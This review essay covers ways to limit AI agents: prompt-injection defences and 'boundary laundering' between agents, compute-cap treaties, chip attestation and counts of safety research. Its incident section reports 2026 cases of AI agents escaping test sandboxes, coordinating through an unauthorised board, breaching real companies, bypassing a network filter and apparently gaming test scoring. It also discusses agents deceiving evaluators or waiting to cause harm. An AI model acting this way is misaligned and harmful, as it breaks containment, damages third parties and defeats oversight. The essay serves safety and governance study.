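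All the remaining successes occurred because one agent treated a piece of text as untrusted but then included it in a message to a second agent, which read the whole message as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. An invoice company could make this mistake by having one agent summarise the mail and another act on the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that boundary laundering is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for.

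Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that the second agent's planning model never sees the data. None of the 949 attacks then succeeded against any model. With that many trials, the true success rate against each model could still be as high as about 0.4%, and attackers who studied the design might succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this as general immunity.

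On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Separating the messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Most failures occurred because the first model had to write the whole program before any model had read the data. If a supplier's letter shows that an invoice covers two purchase orders, an ordinary agent can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for this. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these cases, so the failure rate may continue to fall.

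The guarantee is also narrower than the results might suggest. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's planned branches the agent follows. The tests used no rules about where data could go, and the software can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on a value. A more fundamental limit is that CaMeL assumes the model that writes the program is trustworthy. If that model has the wrong goal, it can put a harmful step in the plan itself, and only those rules or some outside limit would stop it.

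### Restricting control before intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that restricting access should take priority over making agents less intelligent. He gives an agent scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), which means the actions it can actually carry out. Its competence, or ability to affect the world, is

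IKC + KC + C

The first term represents discoveries that need all three. The second represents following known procedures, which takes little intelligence. The third represents the harm that someone with great authority can do while understanding very little. Luuk's example is mediocre rulers who inherit a powerful state.

The formula also equals C × (IK + K + 1). The part in brackets is between 1 and 3, so intelligence and knowledge together can at most triple an agent's competence, while removing its control reduces competence to zero. Much of the conclusion therefore follows from the choice of formula. Luuk presents the formula as a way to keep track of the different routes to harm and doesn't claim it is a measured law.

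He also ran simulations in which agents search for useful discoveries among many useless ideas. He defined an agent's intelligence as the probability that it picks the best available idea instead of a random one, and set it at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. Testing an idea takes the same time for both. In some runs, ten important steps also require authorisation, which makes them 20 times slower in a digital setting and five times slower in a physical one. The table shows the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could.

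| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisation | 90.3 | 10.5 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 |
| Physical, no authorisation | 8,753 | 979 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 |

In the digital setting, authorisation made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that such delays disproportionately slow down intelligent agents, because these agents waste so little time on bad ideas. This is true in relative terms, but authorisation added more time for the ordinary agent (about 56 units) than for the superintelligent agent (about 41).

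The same table supports limiting intelligence. Replacing the superintelligent agent with an ordinary one raised the digital time from 10.5 to 90.3, a longer delay than authorisation caused. Luuk accepts that lower intelligence slows progress substantially in every scenario, but argues that if an AI improves itself very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and that if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge will also work. Less intelligent systems are also less useful, and they can still cause harm by following known procedures or misusing authority. These are good reasons to limit access, but if improvement is very fast, the company would have to put those limits in place beforehand too.

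The most important assumption is that an agent can't bypass the authorisation steps, however intelligent it is. The simulations show how much a boundary would slow an agent that respects it, but the dispute is largely about whether a very capable agent would have to respect it. Luuk also assumes that a more intelligent agent can't find a faster way to test ideas, which he calls the model's strongest commitment. He describes the exercise as an illustration of his framework, not an empirical model of deployed systems.

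Some people hold that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that, if they are right, limits on control are ultimately futile and only alignment remains. But he argues that a flaw alone isn't enough for an agent to bypass those limits. The agent must find the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds, and each of these depends on how people built the particular system. The undecidability theorem doesn't settle whether a bypass is inevitable either.

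The argument is weakest for purely digital systems, where an agent can test ideas and act on them within seconds. Luuk therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or several people's approval. The company could require a manager to turn a key at the bank before any change to the payment cap. The agent might still persuade the manager, but it couldn't turn the key itself. Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode such arrangements because they cause delays.

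### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment meant to isolate them. The following month, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them took part in an attack that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

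METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. This fits Bostrom's argument that an ordinary goal can give an agent a reason to get past a limit.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and according to OpenAI, it did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. In the invoice example, the possible loss is the rate of damage multiplied by the time between reviews. In this attack the rate was high, with hundreds of agents working at once, and nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's identification of the likely attackers.

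Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, some as early as April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable Mythos 5 and an unreleased one. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had misconfigured the tests and that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 computer systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September.

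OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training consulted an outside chatbot after getting past a network filter meant to prevent such access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused other work with its most capable models. The direct harm seems to have been much smaller than in July.

### Bad boundaries or better agents?

One explanation is that the companies built these boundaries badly. The Anthropic cases support this most clearly, since a correctly configured test would presumably not have given a model a route to a real organisation. One of the models was Opus 4.7, whose computer-security skills Anthropic had tried to reduce, so not all the breaches required the company's strongest system. The message board at OpenAI also resembles the storage channels that Lampson described in 1973, in which one program writes something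 that another can read. He thought operators could block these with fairly simple methods once they identified them.

The other explanation is that boundaries weaken as agents improve. OpenAI's September failure came several weeks after the company said it was strengthening its internal controls. The UK AI Security Institute also compared two OpenAI models in a fully simulated network, with some of their safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out an unrequested attack on systems outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison doesn't measure how often either model would escape a well-built sandbox.

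These explanations overlap because a failure can require both a mistake in the system and an agent able to exploit it. Large computer systems nearly always contain some mistakes, and a weak agent may work for months without exploiting them. A stronger agent, or a thousand copies of one, will find more of these mistakes. A boundary that was good enough last year can therefore fail without anyone changing it.

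The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single complicated sandbox than against limiting access in general. A machine with no internet connection doesn't depend on a correctly configured filter, and a bank's payment cap still limits the loss after an agent escapes the company's computers. To learn whether such simple boundaries also weaken, testers would have to try successive models against the same boundary, with the same tools and the same reward for escaping.

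## The view that compute and law should set the limits

If a company asks its bank to cap the payments its AI agents can make, the cap restrains only that company's agents. If a competitor runs its agents without a cap, the careful company is slowed down and the public is hardly safer. A voluntary pause in development has the same weakness, so supporters of legal limits want governments to impose them on every developer at once.

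Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think one country could achieve little alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, adds that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving.

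### Would rivals hold back?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that the incentives may be better than people assume. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If the first country builds it, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that favours that country. If its rival builds it, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the eventual world order is somewhere between what each country wants.

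Suppose the first country values its own order at 100, its rival's at 50, an order between the two at 75 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing gives the first country a 50% chance of its own order (0.5 × 100 = 50), while holding back gives it a 90% chance of the order in between (0.9 × 75 = 67.5), so holding back is better. If the rival rushes and wins, the first country has only a 40% chance of living under the rival's order (0.4 × 50 = 20), so it has a reason to rush too. Each country does best by copying the other, and a credible agreement could keep both from rushing.

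This depends on how much the countries fear each other. If the first country values its rival's order at 0 and the order in between at 50, holding back is worth only 45, and the country will rush even if it is sure its rival won't. Carlsmith also accepts that a government that dismisses the risk of extinction may rush regardless of what others do.

### Two sets of caps

Scher and colleagues would limit computation because it depends on expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The table compares their caps with Aguirre's. The H100 is an AI chip made by NVIDIA that performs almost 10^15 operations per second.

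| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Training registered or monitored above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Cap on running a system | 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s | None |
| Chips supervised above | 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |

The caps on training differ by a factor of 1,000 because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants to rule out a runaway to superintelligence, and admits that his higher cap probably wouldn't prevent an AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would rely on licensing and liability to address that danger. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress toward superintelligence, so they set their cap below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

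Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that cap by mid-2025. Nobody can recall models whose parameters have been published, so the treaty would limit further training of them but would not stop people from running them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could already do catastrophic harm, governments would need more invasive controls on its use.

A developer might also try to get around a training cap by training a huge model in private and distilling it into a small one. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* deal with this by counting every computation that could have affected a model's output, so the small model's total would include the large one's training. The regulator would still have to know that the large model existed.

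### How inspectors would check

The full treaty text in the 2025 version of *An International Agreement* would give each country 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register the chips. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

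The 16-chip figure is consistent with the caps on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold, but it would take a long time to exceed the ban.

The treaty's drafters expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 such chips easily, and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. They would therefore also rely on sales records, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

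A developer could also split a large run among several sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The treaty would treat chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but enforcing this rule would require detecting that the chips were working together.

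Aguirre relies more on the hardware. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running, and would report how much computing they had done. The United States would introduce these rules first and then negotiate the creation of an international agency to oversee them.

### What chips can attest today

Aguirre believes the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of this scheme. Ansari, who reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms, is more cautious. An H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, checks that its basic software is genuine, and can send an outsider a signed report of that check, a process called attestation. The chip also counts its operations, but the counters are for finding faults, and software can access them.

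NVIDIA designed these protections for cloud computing, where several customers share a machine. They don't protect a chip from an owner who can take it apart. Ansari also reports that the secure mode does not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. A regulator could therefore learn that a particular chip is genuine and runs approved software, but could not get a trustworthy total of the compute used in a large training run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that full control through the chip isn't yet available for most hardware.

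Checking a chip's location is closer to being practical. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Most monitoring methods that work now don't depend on the chip. Cloud companies keep billing records, utilities measure electricity, and inspectors can visit data centres. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests ways of estimating how heavily a chip is used without trusted hardware, which could help monitor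 older chips.

Ansari found no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter. He cites estimates that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The treaty's drafters are more hopeful and think owners could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

Even a good meter might not stop a government that opens up its own chips. Ansari thinks it doesn't have to, because altering thousands of chips individually would be impractical and the hardware could make tampering leave evidence for inspectors. He sees a more serious threat in a secret flaw added at the factory, which would affect every chip.

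### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A compute cap limits the number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each one. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a fixed cap after t years allows as much as a cap g^t times higher would allow today. After three years, that is 27 times higher at g = 3 and 216 times higher at g = 6.

Carlsmith and Scher et al. both rely on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The table converts these figures into annual gains and shows how far Aguirre's cap would have to fall to keep the same effect.

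| Annual gain | Where the figure comes from | Gain after three years | New level for a 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of Ho's interval | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2.8 times | Ho's central estimate | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | Figure used by Scher and colleagues | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 times | Fast end of Ho's interval | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | Slightly faster than Ho's interval | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^24 |

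The effect on small clusters is just as important. Sixteen H100s now need two years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days after three years. If it grew sixfold every year, they could do so in less than four days. The treaty body could respond by lowering its thresholds, though the United States or China could veto the change. But Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

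The past trend may not be a good guide. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, so another gain that large could come with little warning. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people would work on it, with less computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a cap on training doesn't restrict.

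Carlsmith uses Ho's estimate to calculate how long a secret project would take to catch up with a leader that had paused. A project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half. The project with 10% could take from 17 to 47 months if the ends of Ho's interval are used instead.

Scher and colleagues would ban both large training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence. They think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce such a ban fairly well at home, but that checking whether a rival has a secret research programme would be much harder. He finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself.

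### Barring agents that plan far ahead

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a more selective ban in 2024. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes the ban's targets as agents that can plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Cohen and his colleagues expect such an agent to deceive people and thwart human control if that helps it reach its goal, so they want regulators to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable ones.

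Regulators usually let a company build a product and then test it before sale. The argument against doing this with advanced agents is that no test would be both safe and informative. If the test gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, the agent may take it. If the test uses a simulation, the agent may recognise the simulation and behave well. Osogami adds that an agent could behave well until a date by which its developer will have released it.

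During OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked a real company, which showed that testing can itself do harm. But the attack also revealed a problem while people could still stop it. The case against testing is strongest for agents too capable to be stopped, so the regulator would have to set the limit somewhere below that level of capability.

Cohen and his co-authors would call a system dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it could have the dangerous abilities. According to Osogami, they don't say how much is enough, and training compute is the only specific measure they suggest. Training compute may indicate how capable a model is, but not whether it plans far ahead.

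A regulator could also inspect the training method. If an action's reward depends on what happens weeks later, training encourages long-term planning, as it did in experiments comparing ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA. But inspecting training would miss a predictor that a user later turns into an agent by adding a short program. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that are easy to adapt in this way, although he doesn't count GPT-4 among them. A narrow definition is easy to evade, but broadening it might cover products that millions of people already use.

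Aguirre proposes increasing the requirements in stages. Developers would have to register any system that was strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before training a system that was strong in all three, they would have to get a safety plan approved. They would also be liable for any harm such a system caused, even if they were not at fault, unless they had shown that it was safe and controllable. This would give companies a reason to build weaker or narrower systems, but Aguirre accepts that liability alone isn't the right way to prevent a large disaster.

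### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami would instead regulate agents by how many actions they take without human involvement. He thinks training compute is a poor measure for agents that do much of their reasoning while in use. Counting the computation they do in use is also difficult, because agents can save results for later, share them with other agents and continue to learn.

In its simplest form, his rule allows an agent to take T actions in a row if people already know that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk. He assumes that designers can identify and remove actions that are harmful on their own. A few of the remaining actions together are probably safe too, but nobody can be sure about a million chosen to achieve a goal. Unlike an impact penalty, the rule doesn't require anyone to measure the state of the world, because the agent's actions are easy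 to observe.

The rule would have little effect without a definition of "action". The invoice agent could use a single command to start a program that makes 10,000 payments. It could also save its plan, wait for a clerk to click "continue", and resume with its action count reset to zero. The clerk would have to understand the plan before restarting the agent.

It is also hard to know that shorter sequences are safe. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a disaster, the true risk per run could still be about 0.3%, which is far too high for a disaster that kills many people. An agent that waits until a certain date to cause harm would pass every trial held before then. The proposal would do more to limit damage between human checks than to show when less frequent checks are safe.

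### Is the delay worth it?

Carlsmith calls deliberate limits on AI development "capability restraint", and thinks governments should at least develop the means to slow or stop it. But delay would lead to deaths if safe superintelligence could cure diseases or prevent other disasters. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% annual risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation.

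Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, Carlsmith calculates that another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks reductions of that size would be easy to achieve in each of the first few years, when researchers could make the most obvious improvements to safety, but perhaps not for decades. He reports that Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which counts only people now alive, supports a delay of a few years at most. Bostrom assumes an annual risk of death of 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high.

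Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as an aviation authority approves aircraft, but there is no neutral authority between rival countries. International inspectors might need secrets to judge whether an American system was safe, and the United States would expect those secrets to reach China. Governments could avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country could become powerful enough to impose its rules on the rest. Either would concentrate a great deal of power.

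Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They accept that their treaty would give up America's lead. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have sometimes dismissed this drawback too quickly, since an authoritarian country that caught up might use AI to make its power permanent.

A country could also expel the inspectors and start training. The treaty's supporters would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes may have to back them up. He suggests building approved data centres where they would be easy to attack. That might deter cheating, but it could lead to war between nuclear powers.

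He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, though he is much less confident about decades. He would use that time for alignment research and have governments decide at each stage whether the next stage was safe enough to allow.

### What the law limits now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Reducing the risks might mean restricting the model, but the Act does not cap training compute. Developers report their own compute figures, and Ansari found no independent technical system for checking them in the EU, the United States or Britain.

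An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but a new president revoked it 15 months later. Britain relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. American export controls come closest to limiting capability, because they restrict which chips buyers in China and some other countries can obtain, but they leave American developers free to train models of any size.

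Since October 2025, tens of thousands of people have signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. By early October, no government had enacted such a ban. If the American bill passed and no other country followed, it might bring only the six-month delay that Scher and colleagues expect from a pause by the United States alone.

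## Whether limits have been neglected, and why

A law can require developers to limit their systems, but researchers still have to find limits that work. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky complained that people worried about advanced AI had neglected one such limit, building AI as a tool that advises but doesn't act. A broader version of his complaint is that researchers put nearly all their effort into giving AI better goals and understanding how models work, and very little into limiting what AI can do. Counts of research papers partly support this, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers are classified as work on limits.

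### What three companies published before mid-2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for every paper that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 and put each in the category that fitted it best.

The largest category, with 31 papers, was about training models with human feedback. Another 19 were on interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings. Only two papers were on unlearning and two on "safety by design", meaning alternatives to today's training methods that might offer stronger guarantees. Three were on power-seeking. None were on control, the attempt to prevent harm from models that may already have bad goals.

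The two largest categories contained 63% of the papers, while unlearning, safety by design and power-seeking together contained 9%. That 9% may overstate the share of work on limits, because the power-seeking category includes research that explains or measures power-seeking without limiting it.

Because these numbers are so small, they depend heavily on which papers were counted. Delaney and colleagues left out company research on unlearning for privacy, such as removing one person's data from a model, and including just one such paper would have raised the unlearning total by half. They also searched for certain words in paper titles, so they missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. They couldn't count unpublished company research. The figures are also out of date, since they stop before most companies began selling agents.

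### A wider count for 2025

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* covers the whole field and lists about 800 links, including blog posts. Its categories are finer, so a reader can try different definitions of a limit. The table starts with a narrow definition and widens it twice.

| What counts as a limit | Outputs | Share of about 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild optimisation (4), guaranteed-safe AI (5) and Scientist AI (2) | 11 | 1.4% |
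| The same, plus data filtering (4) and unlearning (18) | 33 | 4.1% |
| The same, plus AI control (22) | 55 | 6.9% |

Mild optimisation covers methods such as satisficing, and guaranteed-safe AI covers attempts to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal specification. For comparison, the review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, a single interpretability technique that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. It lists 57 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses. On the narrow definition of limits, there were a quarter as many outputs on limits as on sparse coding. On the widest definition, there were more than on sparse coding and nearly as many as on red-teaming.

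The narrow definition is useful for counting the people who are trying to build an agent that is limited by design. But it leaves out a company that has a weaker model check every payment its invoice agent proposes, although that check is plainly a limit. Including such companies would raise the total, and including ordinary security engineering, such as sandboxes and short-lived credentials, would raise it further, perhaps by a lot.

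The review can't show how much work on limiting AI agents has been neglected, because its scope excludes most of that work. According to *Methodology*, the page that explains how the reviewers worked, they left out policy, misuse, products such as secure data centres, and most work on capability restraint. The review is therefore not evidence that researchers have neglected compute caps.

Adding the categories together may also count some papers more than once, because a paper can appear under several headings. The list grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the reviewers say this was partly because they searched more thoroughly. They estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

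Outputs are also a poor measure of effort. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting models' behaviour through repeated training, yet they list only 16 outputs for the stage where most of this work happens. Counting people instead of papers would probably make work on limits look scarcer.

The reviewers also gave their best guess of which basic problems each line of research would help solve. They matched 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to agents' tendency to resist correction. This fits fairly well with the complaint that limits have been neglected, since most limits are meant for cases where an agent's values turn out wrong.

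### Conference papers, people and money

Conference papers give a much larger sample. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The study is mainly about the field's failure to address harm to Black people, but it also counts safety papers by topic. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers in all, 761 were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming, 398 on alignment training and two on control.

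That last figure may be too low, because the *Shallow Review* found 22 outputs on control in a single year. Researchers in this area seem to publish mostly as preprints and blog posts, which Silva and Oduro left out. Their study also has no category for mild optimisation, impact penalties or data filtering. One group of papers is named "Capability Control & Unlearning", but all 398 papers in it are on alignment training, since the scheme has no separate category for unlearning. Papers on unlearning must be under another label.

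The size of the safety field depends on how it is defined. Silva and Oduro counted only research on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. *Brainrot* (2026) also includes work on hate speech and leaks of private or dangerous information, and reports over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025, about 12% of the papers considered. Under this broader definition, the share was 9% in 2022, so the recent growth looks much smaller. The same number of papers on limits would also be a smaller share of this larger field.

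Figures for researchers are rougher. In 2025 about 620 people worked at 68 organisations devoted to technical AI safety, according to an estimate that left out many academics. About 120 of them worked at organisations classed under interpretability, 11 at those classed under control, and 10 at LawZero. But each organisation was put in only one class, so 40 people at Anthropic were counted as interpretability researchers even though the company works on many other safety problems.

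An approach with few publications is not necessarily short of money. The *Shallow Review* did not collect funding figures, but two of the areas with the fewest outputs have had substantial support. Delaney and colleagues note that the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to guaranteed-safe AI, which had five outputs in 2025. LawZero had raised $30 million for Scientist AI, which had two. Both are long projects that may publish more later.

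The counts support the claim that few researchers work on agents that are limited in what they try to achieve, or on capable systems that aren't agents. This claim is narrower than the original complaint. Unlearning and control are small but established subjects, and nobody has counted the engineers who restrict what agents can access.

### Do researchers expect limits to fail?

Many researchers believe that a superintelligence would eventually defeat any limit, which could discourage them from working on limits. If that were the main reason for the neglect, we would expect them to avoid work on every kind of limit that a superintelligence could defeat, and to give that as their reason.

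Control research is a counterexample. Its supporters present control as a complement to alignment, for use with models that people can still supervise, and don't claim that their methods would contain a superintelligence. The subject grew quickly on that basis. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that described itself as control research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is as sceptical of containment as any group in the field, but its researchers still favour limits and now propose an international treaty to cap computing power. The institute had earlier moved away from agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency, which includes work on quantilizers. Delaney and colleagues quote the institute as saying it had grown more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. This doubt is about the speed of the research, and it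 would apply to alignment theory too.

Google DeepMind rejected conservative optimisation for another reason, which was that it expected too great a loss of performance. Scepticism about how long limits last probably explains why so few people try to design a limit for superintelligence, but it explains much less of the shortage of work on limits for the next few models.

### Research that also improves products

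Delaney and colleagues asked how each kind of safety research would affect a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training with human feedback began partly as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users asked, so companies had a strong reason to invest in it.

Research on power-seeking may lead to methods that make AI agents less valuable. An agent that manages a supply chain has to make complicated plans and persist with them, and a method that suppressed these tendencies because they worry safety researchers could also make the agent less useful. The table compares the incentives with the number of papers.

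| Research area | Papers | Would it make products more useful? | What Delaney and colleagues expected of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Yes, greatly | Continued heavy investment |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by showing how models work | No large decline |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, greatly | Somewhat more work if results are promising |
| Power-seeking | 3 | It might make agents less useful | Somewhat more work if models start to seek power |
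| Unlearning | 2 | Only by making wider use acceptable | Somewhat more work |
| Safety by design | 2 | Probably not soon | Little change |
| Control | 0 | Only by making wider use acceptable | More work if outsiders show that it is promising |

If product incentives explain the pattern, the most commercially useful subjects should have the most papers. Human feedback fits this well, but the companies published only three papers on honesty, even though a chatbot that invented fewer facts would be worth a great deal. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the companies may keep valuable results secret, and that some of the research is too theoretical to attract them. The companies could also be withholding work on robustness, because publishing a defence may help attackers get around it.

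Interpretability is also an awkward case because its commercial benefits are indirect. At least 12 of the papers came from Anthropic, which may reflect the company's history and values more than its commercial interests. Values are deliberately left out of the analysis because it is hard to say how they affect the choice of safety topic.

A stronger test is to look at researchers who don't sell AI, and they mostly make the same choices. At three of the largest machine-learning conferences, people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on about a tenth of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. Yet the mix of subjects is much the same as at the companies, with 657 papers on interpretability and nine on control. The companies' incentives can't directly explain this pattern, though companies may influence academics through jobs and access to models.

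Academics have incentives of their own. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post by a newcomer to the field, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author thinks that most of them are not substantive, and that academics write them because new and widely cited papers lead to good jobs. This is only an impression, but it would help explain the popularity of interpretability, since a university group can study a small model cheaply and find something new in it. Showing that a limit holds as an agent becomes more capable would require a series of increasingly capable agents.

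The choices of funders may matter too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was credited in 120 of the conference papers, while the next most credited philanthropic funder was credited in ten. When one foundation is this dominant, its view of a subject can determine whether people outside companies and universities work on it at all. However, the figures don't show that Open Philanthropy declined to fund work on limits.

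### The move from small worlds to language models

Much of the early research on limits, including relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, used gridworlds small enough for a computer to work out every state an agent could reach. By the early 2020s, the most capable systems were language models that mostly answered questions. They didn't move objects around as the gridworld agents did, and nobody could list the states of the world that their answers might lead to.

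If this change caused the gap, limits that suit language models should have attracted more research, and limits defined by states and actions less. This is roughly what happened. Unlearning applies directly to a language model's parameters, and the 2025 review lists more outputs for it than for mild optimisation, guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI combined. The idea behind quantilizers has also survived best as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during training. Silva and Oduro found a similar shift across the field, from understanding models toward attacking and constraining language models.

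If the change of technology explains the neglect, work on impact penalties should revive now that language models have become agents that take actions. Overman and Bayati's 2026 version of attainable utility preservation, for an agent that repairs software, is one sign of a revival. But one paper doesn't establish a trend, and the counts described here don't track impact penalties separately. If such papers are still rare in a few years, when agents are common, the change of technology will no longer explain the neglect well.

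### What is easy to measure

Machine-learning researchers like problems where they can score their results, because a higher score is easy to publish. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of papers on AI ethics. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers draw on systems in actual use, where many limits on access would have to be tested.

Unlearning shows how much a clear test can help. Researchers can compare a model's scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology before and after unlearning. Google DeepMind ran a competition for new unlearning methods, and more than 1,000 teams entered. It is hard to imagine a similar competition for keeping an agent from gaining too much power, because the organisers would first have to agree on how to measure power in a realistic setting.

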